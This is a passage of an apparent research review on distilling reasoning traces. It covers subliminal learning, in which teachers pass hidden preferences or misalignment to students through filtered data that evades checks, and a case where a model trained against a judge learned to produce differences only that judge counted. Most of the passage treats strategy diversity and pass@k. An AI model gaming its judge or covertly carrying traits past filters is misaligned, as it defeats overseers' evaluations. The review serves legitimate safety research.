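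*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to a language model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher as it wrote the numbers, but left the prompt in place, the student acquired almost none of the preference. A vector usually helps to predict the numbers of the model it came from, but not those of a different model, which fits the theorem's requirement that teacher and student start from the same point. In Qwen, however, the vector did not account for the whole effect.

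### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ controls its size. In full fine-tuning, by contrast, every weight can change freely.

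Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the system prompt. At one rank, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the test used none. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from training could therefore miss a trait the student has acquired.

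Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the transfer doesn't require LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need larger ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the weak transfer at very low ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning.

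Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect as adding new sequences, so full fine-tuning seems to need many distinct examples. It may need fewer if the trait is built into the teacher instead of set by a prompt. When Feng and colleagues used a steering vector to give the teacher its preference, fully fine-tuned students acquired it from only 10,000 sequences.

Calling the effect a LoRA artefact is therefore too strong, but Nief and colleagues were right that training choices can determine whether it appears. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so their results show how much is possible, not how much is typical. When they instead chose the rates at which the model best predicted new sequences, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any LoRA rank. Both papers' main results concern simple preferences carried by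 numbers, so neither shows how much LoRA matters for misalignment carried by mathematics traces.

It is also unclear how to prevent the effect without losing useful training. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised students for moving away from their original token probabilities, especially early in training. This cut the average rise in animal preference on GSM8K traces from 3.3 points to 0.9 and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. But in Kitkana and Arora's image classifier, the same method lowered accuracy on the hidden skill only from 55.3% to 49.0%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, penalising large weights in the LoRA correction made transfer much stronger, and one high-rank student's preference for cats rose from 0% to 78%. Limiting how far a student's weights move is therefore not a reliable defence.

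### Transfer between unrelated models

*Subliminal learning across models* (2025), a post from the AI safety research programme LASR Labs, reports that sentiment can pass between model families. A Gemma model answered everyday questions while favouring a target such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. The researchers filtered out answers that referred to the target, using keywords and a language model told what to look for. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining text still came to favour the target or something close to it; some trained on the pro-Stalin data, for example, preferred Lenin.

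According to the post, this effect "isn't strictly subliminal", so it need not contradict the need for a shared base model. The text looked normal but contained faint associations. For instance, the answers favouring New York recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. Any model that has learned the same associations from human writing can pick up such hints, whatever its starting weights.

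Feng and colleagues found more evidence for this explanation in a later dataset of the same kind. About one in 200 answers written to favour Catholicism contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers generated new answers and filtered them more strictly, students trained on the remaining answers named Catholicism about half as often. The rest of the effect came either from subtler hints that the filter missed or from something else.

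The LASR result and Cloud and colleagues' number experiments therefore mostly describe different effects. The LASR effect relies on meanings that many models share, which a better filter might detect, while the effect in the number experiments relies on patterns specific to one base model, which a filter has little chance of detecting.

Traits can sometimes pass between model families, however. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other through numbers, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version of the original paper, therefore extends the condition to "behaviourally matched" base models. Feng and colleagues also trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers,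 up from none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57% to 80%.

Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern when mathematics traces pass between unrelated models, such as when Qwen or Llama students are trained on R1's traces. Training on numbers transferred little of the teacher's traits across model families, even with a million examples, and a mathematical derivation leaves less room for suggestive wording than an answer about climate change. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a student on mathematics traces from a misaligned teacher in a different model family.

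The risk is more serious when the models are related. A developer might train a model on its own filtered traces, use one version to teach the next, or choose a teacher that someone else fine-tuned from the same open model. In these cases, Askin and colleagues' results suggest that a misaligned teacher can make its student substantially worse even when the traces contain only mathematics. Besides checking the traces, the developer would need to test the teacher for misalignment and the student for changes outside mathematics.

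## How the range of solution strategies narrows

A student can end up not using a strategy because its teacher never uses it, or because training leads the student to rely mostly on a few of the methods in the teacher's traces. There is evidence for both effects, but much of it comes from measures that are also affected by wording and wrong answers, so it is uncertain how much variety in mathematical strategies students lose.

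### What counts as a different strategy

Strategy diversity is the variety of main ideas among a model's correct solutions to the same problem. It differs from variety of wording, because a model can phrase one argument in many ways. It also differs from variety of answers, which mostly reflects mistakes because a contest problem usually has only one right answer. Variety of problems is also separate, since a training set can contain many kinds of problem but only one method for each.

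A contest problem from 2019 asks how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One solution splits the towers into cases by the colour of the leftover cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560 to get 1,260. Another puts the leftover cube on top. Every eight-cube tower then corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is

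$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1260.$$

Most people would count these as two different strategies, but other cases are less clear. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as an example and defines a strategy by the decisive step that gives a solution its form. GPT-5.4 solved the problem by counting all $3^8$ ways to colour eight cubes and subtracting those that use too many of one colour. The paper treats this as the same strategy as splitting into cases, although a mathematician could reasonably call it a third strategy.

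Other researchers define different strategies differently. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) treats solving equations by substitution and by elimination as the same method. Counts from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

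### What the measures miss

Researchers use four main kinds of measure, usually on many samples for the same problem:

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unique answers | Share of samples with different final answers | Different routes to the same answer |
| Unique operation sequences | Share of samples with different sequences of arithmetic steps | Whether a new sequence is a new idea or the same steps in another order |
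| Embedding similarity | How close the solutions are when a model turns each text into a vector | Whether a difference lies in the method or the phrasing |
| Clustering by a judge model | Number of groups of solutions that share a main idea | Borderline differences, on which people also disagree |

The number of unique answers falls as accuracy rises. A model that solves a problem correctly 100 times out of 100 gives one unique answer, whether it used one method or ten. Comparing the sequences of operations distinguishes methods reasonably well on GSM8K, where each step is a simple calculation such as 5 + 3 = 8, but would be little use for a geometric proof.

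Embedding measures are the most common. If $e_i$ is the vector for solution $i$, a typical version averages the distance over all pairs of $n$ solutions:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr).$$

Lee, Kim and colleagues compared embedding distance with human judgement. Annotators judged whether the two solutions in each of 80 pairs, all correct solutions to MATH problems, used the same approach. The embedding distance often did not match their judgements. It was large for some pairs that used the same approach and small for some that used different ones. A measure based on shared word pairs also often failed to match.

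Existing measures can mistake different approaches for similar ones, partly because correct solutions to a problem share text such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer, whatever their method. The median overlap in words was 61.2%. Rewording causes the opposite error. Small changes, such as writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, could push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. On larger sets of solutions, the measures could usually distinguish sets with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

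A judge model, GPT-5.2, does better. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Only two of the judge's 12 errors were on the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, so the other ten must be among the 16 pairs that divided the annotators and that the researchers settled themselves. The judge is therefore reliable only when the difference is clear, since it did no better than guessing on the disputed pairs.

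Once a judge has sorted the solutions, researchers can count the groups or calculate a Simpson index,

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of solutions in group $i$. This is the chance that two randomly chosen solutions use different strategies. Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBalance*, applied it to correct AIME 2024 solutions from models trained with three kinds of reinforcement learning. Their own method scored 0.219, and the other two scored 0.102 and 0.146. On one problem, the model trained with their method noticed that a solid fits inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box, while another model used the Cayley–Menger determinant, a formula that gives a volume from edge lengths. These are clearly different ideas, but the scores come from a single seed.

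Judges become much less trustworthy when developers train a model to satisfy them. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a larger reward for correct solutions that a Qwen judge placed in small groups. According to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, the number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.43, compared with a fall to 1.79 without this reward. The Qwen judge's count fell much less, from 2.03 to 1.66, which suggests that the model had learned to produce differences that only this judge counted.

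### Strategies missing from the teacher

Yang and colleagues compared the strategies of four leading models with those on Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community whose members post solutions to contest problems. They chose 80 problems from AIME and the easier AMC contests, and sorted the community's solutions into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They prompted each model once per problem, asking for several distinct solutions. Two AI models checked every solution against the list of strategies, and people settled the 184 of 924 cases where the two disagreed.

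| Source | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the AoPS strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| AoPS community | 217 | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |
| Four models combined | 225 | 81% |

When the researchers asked for only one solution, the models solved between 95% and 100% of the same problems, so their accuracy did not reveal these gaps. The gaps were largest in geometry and number theory. In geometry, the four models together missed 15 of the community's 53 strategies, compared with one of 37 in algebra.

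The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets one response from each against the pooled work of many people. Repeating the request twice on 20 of the problems increased the models' combined total from 144 strategies to 177, but the best single model still found only 39 of the community's 55.

Together, the models found 175 of the community's 217 strategies and 50 valid ones that weren't on its list (last row of the table). Their total of 225 is slightly more than the community's. Each model has a limited range, but the ranges aren't all the same, so a developer who takes every trace from one teacher misses this variety.

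Models also tend to use different methods from people. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), 24% of the models' correct solutions matched no group of human solutions, and 31% of the human solutions matched none from a model. In geometry, the unmatched model solutions often replaced a classical argument with a calculation using coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. A student model trained on such a teacher's geometry solutions would see many calculations and few classical arguments.

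Neither study trained a student, and Yang and colleagues explicitly asked for several strategies. Developers who collect traces usually ask only for a solution, so the teacher can use its default method every time. The traces they collect may therefore contain far fewer strategies than the teacher can produce.

### How the filter can reinforce a favourite method

Suppose a teacher uses method A in 80% of its attempts at a problem and method B in the other 20%. Method A is correct 90% of the time and method B 60% of the time. Out of 100 traces, the correctness filter keeps 72 that use A and 12 that use B, so A makes up 86% of the training set.

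Suppose a student reproduces this mix exactly, with the same accuracy for each method, and then teaches a second student. The filter again keeps 90% of the traces that use A and 60% of those that use B, so A's share of the kept traces rises to 90%.

| Model | Share using A | Share using B | Accuracy | Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 80% | 20% | 84% | 0.32 |
| First student | 86% | 14% | 86% | 0.24 |
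| Second student | 90% | 10% | 87% | 0.18 |

Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, so they go from 4 to 6 to 9. After ten rounds they would be about 231 to 1, and B would have almost disappeared. Accuracy would never exceed 90%, so the later rounds would improve it very little while removing most of the remaining variety.

Filtering raises the share of more reliable methods, even when the teacher uses them less often. In the geometry example near the start of this report, the rarer classical argument was more reliable, so its share rose slightly. Filtering narrows the mix when the method the teacher uses most is also its most reliable. This is probably common, since a model is likely to be good at what it does often.

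The filter also treats each problem separately, so if method A never solves a particular problem, all the remaining traces for that problem use method B. But A may be so common in the traces for other problems that the student uses it by default on a new problem that needs B.

### Longer training on the same traces

A student's range of solution strategies can also shrink during training even when the traces stay the same. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for ten passes through 30,000 rephrased problems with solutions. They saved copies of the model during training and had each copy write 100 solutions to every test problem in GSM8K.

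As training went on, the model's solutions varied less in their final answers, sequences of operations and embeddings. Eventually the model put most of its probability for each problem on a single line of reasoning. This is an example of diversity collapse, in which a model's samples concentrate on a few answers or lines of reasoning.

Some of this narrowing reflects improvement, because the measures included wrong solutions and a better model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. But improvement can't explain all of it, because pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell, while pass@1 kept rising throughout training. The model was therefore becoming less likely to solve some problems.

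In an extreme example, a model early in training has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Later, it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 50% to 70%, but the share of problems it can solve given many attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 70%.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every problem | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
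| Always solves 70%, never the rest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The later model is better for someone who wants one answer and worse for someone who can check two or more. Dang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Gemma, whose chance of solving each problem drifted towards either 0 or 1. They describe the trade-off with a bound. If $\rho$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then on average over all problems

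$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Bigr)^{k/2}.$$

Longer training raises the bound by reducing the average error, but lowers it by increasing the variance between problems. For $k = 2$ the bound is exact. For larger $k$ it can be very loose and greatly understate the drop. In the example above, at $k = 8$, the bound falls only from 0.996 to 0.992, while the true value falls to 0.70.

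### Why a student becomes too certain

These results seem to conflict with the theory that a student should end up at least as uncertain as its teacher, because that theory compares the student with the full variety of the teacher's traces. A student that trains many times on only one trace per problem can memorise those traces, and its training loss and entropy then approach zero. Training on several solutions per problem gives the student more variety to match, and other loss functions can affect entropy differently.

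*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found a similar problem in a model fine-tuned on MATH. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the completion produced by always choosing the most likely next token. That probability was often very high, but only some of these confident answers were right. When such an answer is wrong, drawing more samples mostly repeats the mistake.

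Dang and colleagues found that pass@k can fall while pass@1 is still improving even in a linear classifier, which has no reasoning or strategies to lose. They trained the classifier to separate two groups of points. Once it had separated all the training examples, further training only made its weights larger, which pushed its probabilities towards 0 or 1, and its pass@k then fell.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning may not restore strategies the student has lost. Dang and colleagues studied a simplified case with several equally good actions and one bad one. They proved that two standard algorithms end up choosing a single good action if nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. With a penalty for moving away from that point, one of the algorithms keeps the good actions in their original proportions. A correctness filter does the same for equally reliable methods, so neither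 process makes a rare method more common.

### Averaging an early and a late model

Dang and colleagues found a cheap way to recover much of the lost variety. They averaged the weights of the model after its first pass through the data, $w_{\text{early}}$, with its weights at a later point, $w_{\text{late}}$:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_{\text{late}}.$$

The method, called WiSE-FT, comes from earlier work on making fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data. It needs no extra training, and running the averaged model takes no more compute than running either original.

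With averaging, both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising as the later model trained for longer. On MATH-500, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the final model when the researchers drew many samples and selected one answer. It also reached higher pass@1 with less data when used as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens, made the final model's solutions more varied but less accurate. Its pass@k never reached that of the averaged model.

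The fine-tuned models could still produce some of the correct answers, but ordinary sampling kept repeating the same guesses. Gemma's best pass@4 on GSM8K with ordinary sampling was 0.67, while its four most probable distinct answers would have scored 0.83. A low pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to solve a problem.

### Larger students

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The developers trained one version on about 2.3 million traces from two teachers, R1 and QwQ-32B. The researchers generated 16 responses per prompt, removed the reasoning and compared the final responses. Averaged over 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming and creative writing, fine-tuning on the traces reduced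 embedding diversity by 62%. The variety of words stayed about the same or increased.

On mathematics, between 57% and 64% of the loss of variety remained when the researchers compared only correct responses, so fewer mistakes don't fully explain it. But the original model's correct responses already varied little. Their estimated effective number of different responses was 1.7, compared with between 1.3 and 1.6 for the fully trained models.

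These figures don't show how many strategies the student lost, because the researchers had removed the traces, and traces that use different methods can end with nearly identical final responses. The embeddings also have the weaknesses that Lee, Kim and colleagues describe.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more than two teachers, partly because another version of Olmo, trained on responses from a wider range of sources, lost only 38% of the variety. That version started from the two teachers' student, so it had recovered some of what that student lost. But it also trained on different tasks and without reasoning traces, so the number of teachers may not explain the recovery.

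A student can also keep all its teacher's actions but use them less evenly. *Agent trajectories as programs* measured the entropy of the actions that coding agents take, such as searching files, editing and running tests:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of actions of type $v$. Across 498 sessions, the student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an entropy 0.41 bits lower than its teacher had across 284. Since $2^{-0.41}$ is about 0.75, this is like choosing among a quarter fewer equally likely actions.

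The comparison doesn't include the student before distillation, so it can't show whether training reduced its entropy. Lower entropy isn't necessarily a weakness, since trying many different actions can be a sign that an agent doesn't know how to proceed. The student's successful sessions had lower entropy than its failed ones, and Claude 4 solved 59.0% of the tasks with an entropy of 5.26 bits, while GPT-4o solved 19.8% with 5.76 bits.

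### The dispute over diversity collapse

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, looked for diversity collapse in four public models and found no consistent sign of it. One was the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which its developers had fine-tuned on R1's traces. The other three came from further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1. The table shows how much each score changed from the model's starting point, for all three tests of s1.1 and for the two clearest declines in the other models:

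| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |
| s1.1, AIME 2025 | +11.9 | +10.5 | +10.4 |
| s1.1, AMC 2023 | +5.8 | +9.6 | +9.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC 2023 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |

The results for s1.1 are good evidence that training on R1's traces doesn't have to reduce pass@k. The results for the other models are less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that pass@k falls only when pass@1 falls too. The last two rows of the table are exceptions, but in each, pass@k falls by only about one problem or less.

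The disagreement with Dang and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two groups made different comparisons. Dang and colleagues compared earlier checkpoints of a small model with late ones from the same training run, which had made many passes through simple problems like those in the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared finished models with their starting points. Both results could hold, since pass@k can rise quickly at first, fall later and still end up higher than it began. Hochlehnert and colleagues also stopped at ten samples, and a loss of rare solutions might only be visible with more.

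The result depends on the traces too. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 of R1's responses about mathematics, science and programming for five epochs, and tested it on AIME 2024. Its solutions became less varied, but pass@k didn't fall. Pass@1 kept rising steadily, while pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly after a while. This agrees with the results for s1.1, and the setup is closer to how developers train reasoning models than the Gemma experiment was.

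*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 had a consistently higher pass@k than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from, and concludes that distillation introduced new reasoning patterns. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It compared DeepSeek's student with one trained only on questions that the original model could already answer in some of its samples, and it attributes the gain in capability to new knowledge from the teacher instead of new ways of reasoning. A student might therefore solve more problems because it has learned more facts, even if it uses fewer strategies.

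Pass@k can rise while the number of strategies falls. When Lee, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary reinforcement learning, its pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. Over the same training, the number of approaches in 16 correct solutions to MATH problems fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Students trained on R1's traces may therefore lose strategies even though their pass@k rises. A direct test would use a judge model to count a student's strategies before and after trace distillation, on problems it could solve both times, but none of these studies ran one.

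## Whether narrow traces limit gains in mathematics

Training on more varied traces usually helps a student solve somewhat more problems over many attempts, but changes its single-attempt accuracy much less. This gives only modest support to the fourth premise, that narrowing limits gains in mathematical reasoning, because experiments that vary the traces tend to change their wording, problems or quality as well. Students of a single strong teacher also solve nearly as many problems as the teacher.

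### What a fair test would change

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 problems with at least four known strategies each and builds two training sets. Both sets have four correct traces per problem, written by the same teacher and with the same average length. In the narrow set, all four traces for a problem use the same strategy, while in the varied set each uses a different one. The researcher trains several copies of a model on each set and tests them on new problems. If the students trained on the narrow set do worse, the missing strategies are the likely cause.

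The result could depend on whether the researcher looks at pass@1 or pass@k. Suppose method A always solves 70% of problems and never the rest, and method B solves exactly the other 30%. A student that can't tell which method a problem needs uses A with probability $w$ every time. Its average accuracy on one attempt is

$$0.7w + 0.3(1-w),$$

which is highest when $w = 1$, so the student does best by never using B. With eight attempts, the occasional use of B helps a lot:

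| Student | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 70% | 70% |
| Uses A in 80% of attempts | 62% | 95% |
| Recognises which method each problem needs | 100% | 100% |

A fixed mixture of methods cannot beat the best single method at pass@1, because its accuracy is an average of the individual methods' accuracies. Variety should therefore mostly help at pass@k, unless the student learns to choose the right method or to switch when the first one fails. Long traces allow switching, as when R1 abandoned its straight-line argument for Lagrange multipliers.

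### Similar and different solutions to the same questions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, came closest to this design. They had models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write at least ten correct solutions to each training question. For each question, they picked one group of solutions that were as different as possible and another that were as similar as possible. They trained four small models on each version of the data.

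Their measure of difference looks complicated. They treat the $M$ solutions to a question as points in a network, connect each pair with a strength of one minus their distance $\delta_{ij}$, and compute

$$\zeta = M - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix. But the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is the total connection strength at all the points. The formula therefore reduces to

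$$\zeta = 1 + (M-1)\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between two solutions. Four identical solutions score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. For mathematics, the distance came from embeddings, which often fail to match human judgements of whether two solutions use the same approach.

The table shows the results on MATH-500:

| Student | Pass@1, similar solutions | Pass@1, different solutions | Pass@10, similar solutions | Pass@10, different solutions |
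|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.9% | 25.4% | 40.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 39.2% | 64.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 32.1% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2% | 44.8% | 60.8% | 69.0% |

Different solutions produced an average gain of 1.4 points at pass@1 and 7.4 points at pass@10, as we would expect from the example above. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't produce the same benefit. At a temperature of 1.2, the Llama-3.2-1B student trained on similar solutions reached 42.1% at pass@10, compared with 48.6% for its counterpart at the default temperature of 0.6. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the gap was smaller, 55.8% against 57.4%.

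This comparison is the best evidence that narrow traces limit what a student can do, but it probably overstates the effect. It compares two extremes, and ordinary traces fall between them. Training on several nearly identical solutions is also much like training repeatedly on one, which can make a student overconfident and lower its pass@k even if it loses no strategies. And because several models wrote the solutions, the more varied groups may mix writing styles as well as methods.

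A second task in the same study better separates differences in method from differences in wording. The student must find a route across a grid with blocked points, and a solution is a list of moves, so solutions can differ only in the route they take. Training on more varied routes raised pass@10 by 4.6 to 11.0 points for all four students, but lowered pass@1 for three of them. Results on programming problems were less consistent, with pass@10 changing by +12, −2, +1 and 0 points.

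Li and colleagues also trained the MATH-500 students further with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. The average advantage of starting from varied solutions fell from 7.4 to 4.6 points at pass@10 and stayed at about 1.3 points at pass@1. Starting from varied solutions therefore didn't lead to much better single answers, at least with this amount of training.

The study also reports that models with more varied solutions tend to perform better, but this correlation is less informative than the training experiment. When a model produced too few correct solutions to a question, Li and colleagues duplicated the ones it had. Duplicates have a distance of zero from each other, so weak models scored low on variety partly because they produced fewer correct solutions.

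### Three traces for each problem

Many training sets contain only one trace per problem. *Reasoning Path Divergence* tests whether several different traces per problem work better, using a measure that is meant to respond to method more than to wording. A language model first summarises each trace in three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. If the shorter summary has steps $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the longer one has steps $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the distance between the two traces is

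$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\bigr).$$

The score compares each step in the shorter summary with its closest match in the longer one, so a trace that only adds detail to another or reorders its steps should score low.

One test problem adds two products of quadratic polynomials and asks for the constant term of the result. One solution expands everything. Another uses only the constant terms, which are 1 and −2 in the first product and −1 and 3 in the second, to get $1 \times (-2) + (-1) \times 3 = -5$. The two solutions are more different than 87% of sampled pairs by the new measure, but more different than only 44% by the distance between embeddings of the full traces.

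The measure is still far from perfect. The researchers used it to pick the most different pair of traces for each of 100 problems, and a judge model classified 53% of these pairs as using different strategies, compared with 40% of pairs chosen by embeddings of the full traces and 27% of random pairs. The judge agreed with human labels on 78% of a separate set of pairs.

The traces came from OpenThoughts3, a public collection with 16 traces per problem. The judge found that for 58% of the 1,600 problems that passed quality checks, all the traces used essentially the same strategy. Sampling more traces from a teacher therefore often just adds examples of one method.

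The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 300 traces. One set had 300 random problems with one trace each, and the other had 100 problems with three traces each, chosen to be as different as possible.

| Test | Pass@1, one trace each | Pass@1, three traces each | Pass@16, one trace each | Pass@16, three traces each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 49.3% | 52.6% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
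| Olympiad problems | 42.4% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 68.1% |

The average gain at pass@16 was 2.8 points. The largest gain, on AIME, was one and a half problems out of 30. But the direction was consistent, since pass@16 also rose on all three tests for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again for Qwen3-4B-Base with 3,000 traces instead of 300.

These comparisons also change the problems. The researchers didn't pick the 100 problems at random but chose those whose traces differed most, and such problems may be better training material for other reasons. To separate the two effects, they varied the choice of problems and the choice of traces independently, always with 100 problems and three traces each. The scores on MATH-500 level 5 were:

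| Problems | Traces | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 49.1% | 68.7% | 77.2% |
| Random | Chosen to differ | 50.9% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Chosen for varied traces | Random | 49.8% | 67.9% | 78.4% |
| Chosen for varied traces | Chosen to differ | 52.6% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

The last two rows are close to the fair test because they differ only in the choice of traces. Varied traces added 2.8 points at pass@1, 3.7 at pass@4 and 0.9 at pass@16. On random problems, they added 1.9 points at pass@1 and 0.2 at pass@16. Level 5 of MATH-500 has 134 problems, and the researchers averaged four runs, so 0.9 points is about five extra successes out of 536, and 0.2 points is about one.

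As expected, varied traces did less for random problems, since most of those have only one strategy to choose from. But the effect is larger at pass@1 than at pass@16 in both comparisons, which is the opposite of what a wider range of strategies should produce. Either the differences are mostly noise, or the selected traces are better in some way other than variety. The collection had no reference answers, so the researchers couldn't keep the share of correct traces equal.

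Training on three different traces per problem instead of one also changed the variety of the students' own solutions only slightly. On problems that a student solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average distance between correct solutions, multiplied by 100, rose from 15.2 to 15.8. On problems it solved more often, the distance fell from 13.3 to 12.6. The researchers interpret this as sensible behaviour, with more exploration on hard problems and less on easy ones. But a change this small is weak evidence that new strategies caused the higher pass@16.

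Using more traces per problem leaves room for fewer problems if the total stays at 300. The researchers tried several ways of dividing it:

| Traces per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 2, chosen to differ | 52.4% | 78.0% |
| 3, chosen to differ | 52.6% | 79.3% |
| 4, chosen to differ | 52.2% | 79.1% |
| 5, chosen to differ | 53.9% | 78.5% |

Pass@16 is highest with three traces, but three beat four by only one success out of 536. Pass@1 is highest with five. A developer could reasonably use three to five traces.

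### Varied moves and several teachers

A trace can also be varied within itself, by checking its work, backtracking and exploring alternatives. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, call these moves "reasoning strategies", although they are not mathematical ideas. They collected R1's traces on a broad range of academic questions and had a language model label the moves in each. They then favoured traces with about five to eight different moves and compared them with random traces and with traces chosen for their length. The table shows pass@1 on MATH-500:

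| Student and number of traces | Random | Varied moves | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 61.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100,000 | 67.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500,000 | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 | 80.8% | 80.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500,000 | 83.1% | 83.6% | not tested |

Llama gained up to 3.1 points from training on traces with varied moves, while Qwen gained almost nothing. Choosing longer traces worked about as well, even though the traces with varied moves were about as long as random ones. Each selection method also picks different questions, so some of the gain may come from harder problems.

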